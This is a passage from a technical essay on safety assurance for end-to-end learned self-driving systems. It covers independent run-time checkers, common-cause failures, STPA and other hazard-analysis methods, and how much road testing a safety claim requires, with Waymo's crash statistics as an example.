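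The guarantee also depends on the values used in the formula. If worn tyres limit the taxi's braking to 5 m/s², the safe gap is 28 metres, and a checker that still assumes 7 m/s² will approve a gap 7 metres too short. More cautious values reduce this risk but make the car less practical. In the extreme case, the checker assumes the front car could stop instantly, so the taxi must stay 33 metres behind every moving car, the same gap it would need behind a parked one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

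### Moving the high requirement to the checker

An independent checker appeals to safety engineers in large part because the learned driver, the hardest part of the car to analyse, no longer has to carry the highest safety rating. Under ISO 26262, ASIL decomposition lets a team put the full ASIL D requirement on a sufficiently independent checker, with its fallback, and rate the learned driver QM. The traditional methods work much better on the checker, because engineers can write its rules, trace them to safety goals and inspect the code.

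Hobbs and colleagues add that the checker doesn't get harder to verify as the driver grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when the driver changes. A company that retrains its network every few weeks would benefit a lot from this.

The taxi's fault tree also gets its AND gate back. The car now hits a pedestrian only if the learned driver fails to brake and the checker doesn't correct it:

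P(no braking) = P(driver fails) × P(checker misses | driver fails)

Suppose the driver fails in one encounter in 10,000. The limit for the whole car is 10⁻⁷, so, leaving aside brake failures, the checker may miss one of the driver's failures in 1,000:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The one-in-1,000 target may be difficult to meet, even for a component that only has to stop the car in an emergency, because it applies to encounters in which the driver has already failed, and these may be unusually hard. If the checker uses the same sensors and misses 5% of the driver's failures, the car fails in 5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, fifty times the limit.

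| Share of the driver's failures that the checker misses | The car fails to brake | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 times |
| 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 times |
| 100% (no checker) | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 times |

The 60% row shows what would happen if the driver and checker failed equally often and their errors were as correlated as those of the image-recognition networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested. A checker that missed 5% of the driver's failures would prevent the other 95%, which is a large improvement but not enough to justify treating the driver as unimportant.

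The calculation also uses the driver's own failure rate, for which a QM rating requires no evidence. Without evidence, the team would have to allow for a driver that fails at every encounter, and the checker alone would need to achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. To rely on a rate of 10⁻⁴ for the driver, the team needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure, as it did for each sensor channel. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

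### When the driver and the checker fail together

Suppose 95% of the driver's failures are bad plans for pedestrians it has detected, and the other 5% occur because low sun and spray hide a pedestrian from its sensors. A checker that uses the same detections could catch all the bad plans, but it would approve every trajectory towards a hidden pedestrian because its input would show an empty road. Even with perfect rules and no bugs, it would miss 5% of the driver's failures.

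This is a common-cause failure between driver and checker, and the checker's overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. In this example, the hidden pedestrians make up five encounters in a million, so a checker could detect 99.9995% of all pedestrians and still leave the car fifty times over its limit.

The learned driver and the checker can share more than sensors. If both run on one computer, a power failure can disable both. If both use networks trained on the same recordings, both may fail to recognise the same unusual vehicle. An error in a shared map can lead both to treat a forbidden turn as legal. They can also share a wrong assumption about the road, such as that the tarmac is dry, in which case the checker will brake too late on ice.

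The mathematics of run-time assurance doesn't cover most of this. In the theory that Hobbs and colleagues set out, a verified checker keeps the system safe however bad the main controller is. But the theory assumes that the checker knows the system's true state, including its position, its speed and the location of every obstacle. Auto GCAS comes fairly close to meeting this assumption because a fighter aircraft measures its own motion well and the ground stays where the terrain map shows it. A driverless taxi has to use sensors to locate obstacles, which can move.

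Even in the easier case, the published reliability is low by the taxi's standard. Hobbs and colleagues mention that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more once they knew it was 98% reliable. If that means it prevents 98% of the collisions it should, it misses one in fifty, which is twenty times the share the taxi can allow.

A checker that shares the driver's perception can still help a lot when the driver's main weakness is planning. In simulations by Ljungbergh and colleagues, a simple braking rule that used UniAD's own detections prevented most of its crashes with stationary cars.

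Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect each object. They aim for no more than one fatality in 10⁹ hours of driving, and expect to validate the sensing with only about 10⁵ hours of recorded data. Two independent subsystems that each failed once in about 32,000 hours would fail together once in 10⁹ hours, and 95,000 failure-free hours would support that failure rate for each subsystem. As with the taxi's camera and lidar, the reduction in required data depends entirely on the assumption that the subsystems fail independently.

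The taxi's team can't easily avoid that assumption by testing. To show that the checker misses at most one in 1,000 of the driver's failures, the team would need to see it catch about 3,000 failures without a miss. If the driver fails once in 10,000 encounters, that takes 30 million encounters, as many as testing the complete car against its limit of 10⁻⁷. The team could instead feed the checker thousands of deliberately bad trajectories. This would test its rules well but reveal little about shared causes, because the sensors work normally while engineers insert the bad plans.

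Retraining can also change the shared failures. The checker's code stays valid when the driver changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but its miss rate depends on which failures it has to catch. If a new driver plans better but sees no better, the checker will miss a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose retraining removed every bad plan in the example above but left the failures involving hidden pedestrians. The driver's failure rate would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the checker would miss all the remaining failures, and the car would be no safer than before.

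### Giving the checker its own perception

The obvious remedy is for the checker to detect obstacles separately. It can work with less information than the driver needs. If it only has to prevent collisions, a programmed detector that finds solid objects without identifying them may be enough.

*Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a check can work. In the paper, cars save energy by letting a remote server track objects or plan trajectories. Since the server or the wireless link could deliver corrupted data, the car checks the results against its own sensors. It has to judge a plan without repeating all the work behind it. Checking an end-to-end driver is a similar problem, though the paper doesn't test one.

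The car can find tracked objects that don't exist by comparing each one with the car's own detections and flagging any that have no detection nearby. Objects missing from the tracks are much harder to find, because sensors produce some clutter and a detection without a matching track could be a person or noise. To tell them apart, the car would have to track objects over time, which is the work it had handed to the server.

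Dehler and colleagues therefore check the planned trajectory rather than checking for missing objects directly. The trajectory fails if it passes through an object the car itself has detected or through an occupied cell of a grid map, which divides the surroundings into small squares and marks those that contain something. It also fails if it leaves the route boundaries on the car's map. If the trajectory fails any check, the car switches to its own software and waits for a set time before it uses the server again.

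For the taxi, a lidar grid could catch the driver's failure to recognise a person in unusual clothing, because the clothing doesn't have to look like anything in the training set. It might not help with spray, which also scatters laser light. A grid would also treat a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle. To stop the checker from braking for bags, the designers would have to add some recognition, probably with a trained network, which would make the checker more like the driver it is meant to check.

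### What Waymo and Nvidia have disclosed

Waymo uses what it calls an independent onboard validation layer to check every trajectory the driver proposes. The layer compares trajectories with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer is itself "AI-based". It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. An assessor therefore couldn't treat the whole layer as a short list of readable rules, although some of its limits may be written as readable rules.

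Waymo's posts don't make clear how independent the layer is. Waymo says its world decoder generates the trajectories and also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relied mainly on these signals and the model's readable outputs, an object missing from the encoder's list could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo may well give the layer other inputs, but its posts don't list them or report the layer's miss rate or false-rejection rate.

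The best public evidence for the design is the safety record of the complete car. Waymo reports a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers. That figure covers the driver and checker together, on the roads where Waymo operates, so it doesn't show how much the checker contributes.

Nvidia's design has two complete driving systems. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes an end-to-end system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", with redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, Nvidia's Matt Cragun said at a Japanese industry conference in September 2026 that each system generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and chooses one in real time. TechInformed (2026) quotes a slightly different account from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in which a "policy and safety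 evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when it isn't confident about the situation.

If the learned driver is confident in a wrong trajectory, an evaluator that checks only confidence would let it continue, while one that tests the learned and classical trajectories against the same obstacles could still stop it. But if the learned driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the classical system has missed, an arbiter that gives priority to the classical system will overrule the correct choice. The arbiter is therefore a single point of failure and needs a high safety rating of its own.

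NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on its Alpamayo driving model independent. As evidence for the wider system, Kani cites the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses it and was the best performer of 2025 in the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. Those tests cover crash protection and driver assistance in a car with a human driver, so the award is little evidence of how often the arbiter would fail in a driverless taxi. Kani also reports that Nvidia's operating system conforms to ASIL D, but a sound operating system can run an unsafe driving program. Nvidia's customers in Europe can't yet provide a record of driverless operation either. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the projects Nvidia presented in Berlin in October 2026 was a full commercial service on public roads.

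The most detailed published account of such checks comes from Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia. They analysed an example end-to-end driving system with HySAFE-AI, their adaptation of FMEA and fault trees, and then added checks for the failures they found. A policy monitor estimates how uncertain the end-to-end planner is and whether its input is unlike the training data. A safety evaluator checks trajectories against rules and physics. An arbiter then selects the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both. In the revised fault tree, events that could previously cause a crash alone now cause one only if there is at least one other failure.

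The two checks partly complement each other. A confident plan to turn 90 degrees at motorway speed would pass the policy monitor and fail the safety evaluator. A plan to drive through an undetected pedestrian would pass the safety evaluator's physics checks, so only the policy monitor could stop it, and only if the scene looked unfamiliar. Pitale and colleagues estimate the improvement by expert judgement and don't measure how often the checks miss a failure. Their fault tree shows where independence is needed but provides no evidence that it exists.

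Similar designs seem to be spreading. At the Japanese conference, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said the mainstream approach in development is a hybrid that uses rules for safety constraints and end-to-end AI for judging situations.

### False rejections and late ones

The taxi's checker tests 36,000 trajectories an hour. If it wrongly rejects one in a million, the taxi will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. To limit unnecessary stops to one in 10,000 hours, the checker could wrongly reject only one trajectory in 360 million. The taxi's second safety goal forbids such stops because they can cause rear-end collisions.

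How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm an interruption does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen many times unnecessarily as long as they never close on anyone. The taxi can kill someone either by missing a pedestrian or by making a needless emergency stop.

The checker can avoid many false rejections by waiting, because the learned driver will usually brake by itself. To decide how long Auto GCAS should wait, its designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

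Waiting leaves less room for delay, though. ASTM's 2017 edition adds up the time for sensing, for the monitor's decision and the switch, and for the recovery to take effect. If these take 0.2 seconds in total, the taxi travels almost 3 metres, so the checker must reject the trajectory about 17 metres from the pedestrian instead of 14. Pitale and colleagues acknowledge that their extra checks need computing power and could slow the system's response.

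If the learned driver regains control as soon as the danger clears, it may drive straight back into danger, and the car will alternate between braking and accelerating. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Repeated interventions can also be a warning, and the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treats several recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function isn't working properly.

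### When there is no safe fallback

A fallback has to bring the vehicle to a state in which it can safely stay. A drone may be able to land, and an aeroplane can circle at a safe height. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than the trajectory the checker rejected. Braking also fails to prevent some crashes, such as those with oncoming and crossing cars in the UniAD simulations.

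The fallback could instead steer to the hard shoulder or drive on to a safe place. It would then have to find a free path and predict what other drivers will do, which makes it much harder to verify. Nvidia's classical system is this kind of fallback. Dehler and colleagues likewise assume that the car's own software can handle every driving situation when the remote server fails. If engineers could build a simple, fully verified program that handled every situation, they would have much less need for a learned driver.

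Hobbs and colleagues also describe an approach that doesn't require a verified fallback controller. The checker stores the most recent plan it has confirmed will end safely, and the vehicle follows that plan whenever a new one fails the check. The taxi could always keep such a plan for pulling over. But a stored plan is safe only for the scene in which the checker approved it, and a pedestrian may have stepped into its path since then.

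The input checks in the ASTM standard raise a similar problem. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery if a system that supports it has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then flies without protection. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so if the checker loses its sensors, the car has to stop without being able to check that its path is clear.

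## Analysing hazards in a system that cannot be split into components

Even with an independent checker, the taxi's team has to work out how the learned driver could cause harm. In the modular taxi, the team did this by following the design from one component to the next. When one network does detection, prediction and planning, the team has to divide the analysis some other way. Several methods offer a way to do this, but the division helps only if each part can have a testable requirement.

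### Control loops instead of components

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats safety as a control problem. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) argues that analysing components separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together, with no feedback loops between them. It gives examples of accidents in which nothing broke, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, its landing sensors picked up the vibration. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

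*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps, the first of which is to define the losses analysts want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the taxi, one loss is the death of a pedestrian, and the matching hazard is that the taxi gets too close to a pedestrian to stop.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they get. The taxi's network commands the brakes, steering and throttle, and the camera and lidar provide feedback. The diagram also includes people, such as the managers who approve each new version of the network.

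In the third step, analysts take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the taxi's brakes |
|---|---|
| Not giving it causes a hazard | The network doesn't command braking when a pedestrian is in the taxi's path |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The network commands hard braking when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind |
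| It comes too early, too late or out of order | On a dry road at 50 km/h, the network commands full braking only 10 metres from the pedestrian |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The network releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front of the moving taxi |

These rows look a lot like the results of applying FMEA prompts to the network's output, but STPA also specifies the context in which each command is dangerous. For example, "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving" (Thomas, 2025, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*) describes a command that would be harmless in a stationary car.

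Engineers can turn each unsafe action into a requirement by reversing it. The third row becomes the requirement to command full braking at least 14 metres before the pedestrian. The last row becomes a requirement to keep braking until the taxi has stopped or the pedestrian has left its path. The team can test both requirements on a monolithic network, and they stay the same when the network changes. Engineers can do the same for unsafe actions by managers, such as approving a new version that nobody has tested with children in the road, which an FMEA of the car's components would not include.

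### Where the analysis reaches the network

In the fourth step, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe action. Thomas sorts the causes by where the control loop goes wrong. If the taxi doesn't brake, low sun and spray may have hidden the pedestrian from its sensors. Or the network may have commanded braking correctly, but the command was lost on the way to the brakes or the road was icy. The team can investigate all of these causes without looking inside the network.

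The difficult case is when the sensors showed the pedestrian clearly and the network still didn't brake. Thomas tells analysts to ask why the controller would make that decision, and gives them a general model of a controller to work through. This includes a process model, which is the controller's representation of the world, and a control algorithm, which chooses a command based on it. Analysts can also ask the experts, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project.

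Applying this model to the Mars lander reveals two flaws: the process model wrongly indicated that the lander was on the ground, and the software lacked a rule against shutting down the engines without a current landing signal. Thomas reports that the original safety assessment, which used fault trees and a form of FMEA, overlooked the missing rule.

Nobody can answer the question this way for the taxi's network. No expert wrote its decision rule, and nothing in its design separates a model of the street from the choice of a command. The team could suggest that the training data contained too few similar scenes, but that explanation fits almost any failure. STPA still produces good requirements for the network's commands, but it can't trace a violation to a part that someone could specify or repair.

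### Following the model back through its development

Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, try to get past this point by applying STPA to the way a model is made. They divide its life cycle into information gathering, data preparation, closed-loop training, verification and deployment. They treat the work at each stage as a control action, so leaving something out of the training scenes can be unsafe, just as failing to brake can. They also analyse the model's inner modules, which handle perception, navigation, and prediction and planning.

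The case study is a highway driving system that steers, accelerates and brakes, and must ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. The analysis lists 14 unsafe control actions and traces some of them to causes and requirements. The table gives one example from each stage.

| Stage | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Developers leave out cars weaving between lanes at slip roads | They overlook regional differences in road design | Build a scenario library covering several regions |
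| Data preparation | The system doesn't resolve conflicts between sensors at high speed | It gives priority to the wrong sensor | Keep assessing how reliable each sensor is |
| Training | The perception module learns to detect road debris poorly | The data contain too few examples of small objects | Build a dedicated dataset with labelling standards |
| Verification | The validator overlooks conflicting paths in dense traffic | The test scenarios don't include enough such traffic | Build a test library and set coverage criteria |
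| Deployment | The car leaves its operational design domain without alerting the driver | The monitor is insensitive to sudden changes | Install a more sensitive monitor |

Kou and colleagues say that ordinary STPA, which focuses on operation, would miss most of the 14. They point to gaps in the training scenes, such as missing slip-road traffic and sharp light changes at tunnel entrances, and to flaws in how the modules learn. But they chose these 14 to illustrate UniSTPA's wider coverage, and they don't report having a team analyse the same system with ordinary STPA. Such a team could have included the developers in its control structure, or traced missed debris back to the training data in STPA's fourth step.

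All 14 actions also lead to the same six hazards, such as failing to keep a safe distance. UniSTPA therefore found more causes of known hazards rather than new hazards. Knowing these causes is still useful, because developers can add tunnel entrances to a dataset more easily than they can work out why a network failed at one.

But the requirements are too vague to test. None in the published tables has a numerical limit, so an assessor wouldn't know how small a piece of debris the car must detect, or from how far away. The stop-sign detector's requirements, by contrast, gave a distance, a position error and a detection rate.

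UniSTPA also depends on the model having modules. Kou and colleagues say they study modular end-to-end systems, although they describe their method as decomposing the "black box". Three of the 14 unsafe actions belong to the training of a named module. The monolithic taxi has no perception module, so its failure to detect debris cannot be traced to one. A fourth action concerns conflicts between sensors, which the taxi would have to resolve inside the network. The other ten actions would still apply, so UniSTPA can help with a monolithic system mainly by examining the work around it.

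### Scoring the blocks of a model

HySAFE-AI, the adaptation of FMEA and fault trees by Pitale and colleagues at Nvidia, divides a reference architecture that they assembled from published driving models into blocks. An encoder compresses camera images into lists of numbers, and other blocks use these to predict how the scene will develop. A decoder turns the prediction into video, and a separate planner produces the car's path.

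For each block, Pitale and colleagues match the traditional FMEA prompts to ways AI models fail. "Incorrect value", for example, corresponds to a hallucination, such as a phantom pedestrian crossing a motorway. One possible cause is quantisation, which stores the network's numbers less precisely so that the model can run on a car's computer.

Experts then give each failure a risk priority number, the same product of severity, frequency and difficulty of detection that the ML FMEA uses. For the phantom pedestrian caused by quantisation, this gives

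9 × 7 × 4 = 252

After the team adds a monitor that estimates the model's uncertainty, the calculation becomes

9 × 7 × 1 = 63

The risk score falls by three-quarters because the experts changed the detection rating from 4 to 1, with no measurement to support the change. On the usual FMEA scale, a 1 means detection is almost certain. Had the experts lowered the rating only to 3, the score would have been 189.

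For all eight failures in their table, severity and frequency stay the same and detection falls to 1. Each improvement therefore depends only on how hard the experts had previously thought the failure was to detect. A failure with an initial detection score of 4 improves by 75%, and one with a score of 2 improves by 50%.

Some of the measures don't improve detection. Training a model to cope with quantisation should make the resulting errors less common, but the table leaves their frequency rating unchanged and lowers the detection rating from 3 to 1. The scores can help a team decide what to work on, but an assessor shouldn't treat the drop from 252 to 63 as evidence that the car became safer.

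Engineers could set measurable requirements for some blocks. People can read the decoder's video, for example, so testers could count the phantom pedestrians in it. But the planner takes its input from earlier blocks, not from the video, so a correct video wouldn't prove that the plan was sound. The same is true of UniAD's list of objects. The blocks themselves stay in place after retraining because engineers designed them, but the meaning of the numbers passing between them may change.

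### Splitting up the task

A team can avoid analysing the network's internals by dividing the network's task instead. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated delivery drone. They used reinforcement learning to train one network to fly the whole mission, then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. To test obstacle avoidance, they started the drone on one side of a tree and put its target on the other.

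In 20 flights without wind, the drone always reached the target. They then added wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees instead of one and no wind, the success rate was 90%. A phase of the mission can have a requirement, because testers can set a minimum success rate for it and measure the result. The phases also stay the same when the team retrains the network, although the team has to measure the rates again.

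The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s. Twenty successful flights show only that the failure probability is below about 14%, and the drone had begun to fail at 4.5 m/s. Even without wind, it flew closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum in their safety constraint. They planned to retrain it with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for future work.

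Testing each phase separately can also miss problems that carry over from one phase to the next. The tester chooses where the drone starts in each test, but on a real mission its position and speed at the tree depend on the previous phase. The taxi's team could test approaching a crossing separately from turning a corner, but it would also have to test approaching a crossing just after turning a corner.

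*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the task by function and driving situation. Its method, RAISE, is for driving systems that take instructions in ordinary language, such as SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in the CARLA simulator. These instructions create a new hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

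The hazard analysis covers five functions, including processing the camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as being at a junction, overtaking and reversing. It describes what a malfunction of each function would do in each situation and rates the risk. It also extends the usual method with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. A car that rejected every instruction would never follow a dangerous one, but it might not reach its destination.

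The result is a safety case with goals such as rejecting dangerous instructions at a junction. A team could test that goal on a model with any internal structure by giving it 1,000 such instructions and counting how many it follows. Someone would first have to label the instructions, since Yu and colleagues found that whether an instruction is dangerous depends heavily on context. The goal of processing camera images properly is much harder to test, because a monolithic model has no separate output for image processing.

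The nine situations are also too broad for the pedestrian hazard. They describe what the car is doing, so failing to brake for a pedestrian could come under "remaining at constant speed", whether at noon or in fog at night. The taxi's team would have to divide them further before it could set useful error limits. The whole argument applies only to driving in CARLA, so it can't yet support a claim about public roads.

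Dividing the task doesn't reduce the testing either. The same network handles every situation, so the team can't multiply failure rates as it did for two independent sensors. It has to add them, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

P(failure) = P(fog) × P(failure | fog) + P(no fog) × P(failure | no fog)

Suppose 1% of the taxi's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and the team allots half of its 10⁻⁷ limit to them. The network may then fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the foggy encounters, and the team needs 600,000 such encounters to support that figure. Supporting the other half of the limit takes about 59 million encounters without fog, whereas testing the whole limit at once takes 30 million. Dividing the task shows where the network fails, but it about doubles the testing required.

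### Checking the organisation that builds the car

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, James Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) takes Wayve's AV2.0 as its case study. AV2.0 uses a single network for the whole driving task, so the paper is a direct attempt to build a safety case without components. It divides up the company's work. Most of the researchers are at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve.

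The framework uses Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases in which the writers also record objections to their own argument, called defeaters. They must answer each objection or openly accept the remaining risk. The Warwick framework splits development into requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment work, and divides these into 15 steps, such as test planning and incident handling. For each step, the team examines five factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials and the working environment. A sixth factor, measurement, checks the evidence for each of the other five. The complete safety case therefore has at least 150 parts:

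15 × 5 × 2 = 150

Evidence can be given for each part, but the published examples contain little about how the car drives. The evidence that suitable people planned the tests is their résumés and a report confirming that they are qualified. Other examples rely on requirement documents and audits. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) distinguish a product argument, which relies on features of the vehicle itself, from a process argument, which relies on how people developed and assessed it. They want a safety case to include both.

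The Warwick examples are almost entirely process evidence. A good test manager makes good tests more likely, but the manager's qualifications can't show that the taxi brakes for a child. The framework can include results from braking tests, because it counts test results as materials. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current, qualitative measures aren't enough for complex evidence.

A team can't identify the hazards with the framework alone. Near the top of the argument, the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe becomes a claim that it meets all its requirements, with a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. If the taxi's team had overlooked the danger of releasing the brakes too soon, they could fill in all 150 parts and still have no requirement to prevent it. They would need STPA or another hazard analysis to support the side claim.

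### How the divisions compare

| Method | What it divides | Evidence each part can receive | Whether the division survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Control loops and their commands | Tests of what the network commands in a given context | Yes |
| UniSTPA | Development stages and inner modules | Checks of data and test coverage, and tests of modules | The stages do, and the modules do if the design keeps them |
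| HySAFE-AI | Blocks of a model's architecture | Expert ratings so far, and tests where a block's output is readable | The blocks do, but the meaning of the numbers between them may change |
| RL-STPA | Phases of a task | Success rates, including under wind and other disturbances | Yes |
| RAISE | Functions and driving situations | Tests of the model's behaviour | Yes |
| Warwick framework | Development steps and production factors | Qualifications, documents, audits and test results | Yes |

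A division can stay valid after retraining even though the evidence attached to it doesn't. The taxi's braking requirement is the same in every version, but each new network must pass the test again. A test manager's résumé, however, stays valid because it contains no information about the network.

For the monolithic taxi, the best starting point seems to be STPA combined with a division by driving situation, which together give the team requirements it can measure at the network's output. The team can then use UniSTPA's development stages to find possible reasons why a new version fails, and the company can use the Warwick framework to organise its records. None of these methods gives the team a component with its own failure rate.

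### Whether the methods find real hazards

A hazard analysis can be neat and still miss a fatal hazard. To measure how well a method works, researchers need a list of real hazards compiled without that method.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran one of the few controlled comparisons of safety analysis techniques, reported in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups and had each group analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used a different method on each system, so every method had three trials.

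| Method | Average share of safety requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the shares "recall", which normally means the proportion found of everything there was to find. They divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, so the figures don't show how many hazards all the groups missed. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement for a system or the total counted duplicates. If it counted duplicates, three methods that each found every hazard would have scored only 33%.

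The students using STPA produced more requirements, and of more types. But most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and none of the systems used a trained network.

Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim for STPA, that in every comparison so far it found all the causes older methods identified and many more. In some cases the analysts didn't know that the system had already been in an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. These cases are a better test because the accident provides an independent answer to check the analyses against. But their handbook doesn't give the number of such cases, and Leveson and Thomas have an obvious interest in the method. They also say that STPA takes much less time than the alternatives, which is the opposite of what happened with the students.

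Sandia National Laboratories used a similar outside check for HAZCADS, a method for nuclear plants that combines STPA with fault trees. Analysts applied it to real plant systems with known problems and compared the results with earlier investigations. According to Sandia, analysts using HAZCADS always found the root cause, along with many other possible failures. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of those other failures could actually happen, or how well the method would work for a learned driver.

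*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) combines STPA with two other methods. It reports 100% coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods. But it also says that some hazardous states may be unknown in advance, so the 100% can't refer to every real hazard. Its 1,880 simulations show how braking and steering compare at a T-junction at different speeds, levels of road grip and times to collision.

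The taxi's team could test the methods more fairly by giving separate groups of analysts an earlier version of the network without its record of crashes and near misses. Each group would use one method, and the team would count how many of the recorded incidents that group had anticipated.

The overlap between the groups' lists would also give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one group finds 30 hazards, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second group found 40% of the first group's hazards. If it also found 40% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 between them, so about 12 are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both groups are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the same obscure ones.

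## Testing the whole system and keeping the evidence valid after retraining

The monolithic taxi's network has no components with their own failure rates, so the team has to measure how often the whole car fails. By the 3/*N* rule, the team needs about 30 million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the car meets its limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per encounter. If the car fails once, the requirement rises to about 47 million encounters.

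### How much driving a demonstration takes

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. If *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a death and *C* is the desired confidence, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, which gives the 3/*N* rule its 3. The result is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

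The taxi's target is even stricter, partly because the team counts every failure to brake, including those that kill nobody. At 25 mph, 300 million hours is 7.5 billion miles, 27 times as far.

The 275 million miles are also a best case, because they would be enough only if nobody died. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a million hours of testing can't reliably distinguish a car that crashes once in a million hours on average from one that never crashes. The first car has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a crash.

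A team needs fewer test miles if it already has good reasons to trust the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) combines road tests with earlier evidence through a cautious form of Bayesian inference. In one example, this cuts the required distance without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million. Once deaths occur, the required mileage becomes prohibitive again. A modular car has an advantage in providing the earlier evidence because its team can test the parts before the car goes on the road.

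### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data page. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. But Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

Waymo counts the crashes that it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares these with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts the human figure upwards to account for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report.

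| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human figure as exact. Even the pessimistic end of each interval is a large improvement. But the figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, so a few more would change it noticeably.

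The gains differ by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, which matters for the taxi's second safety goal of avoiding needless braking.

### How far the comparison holds

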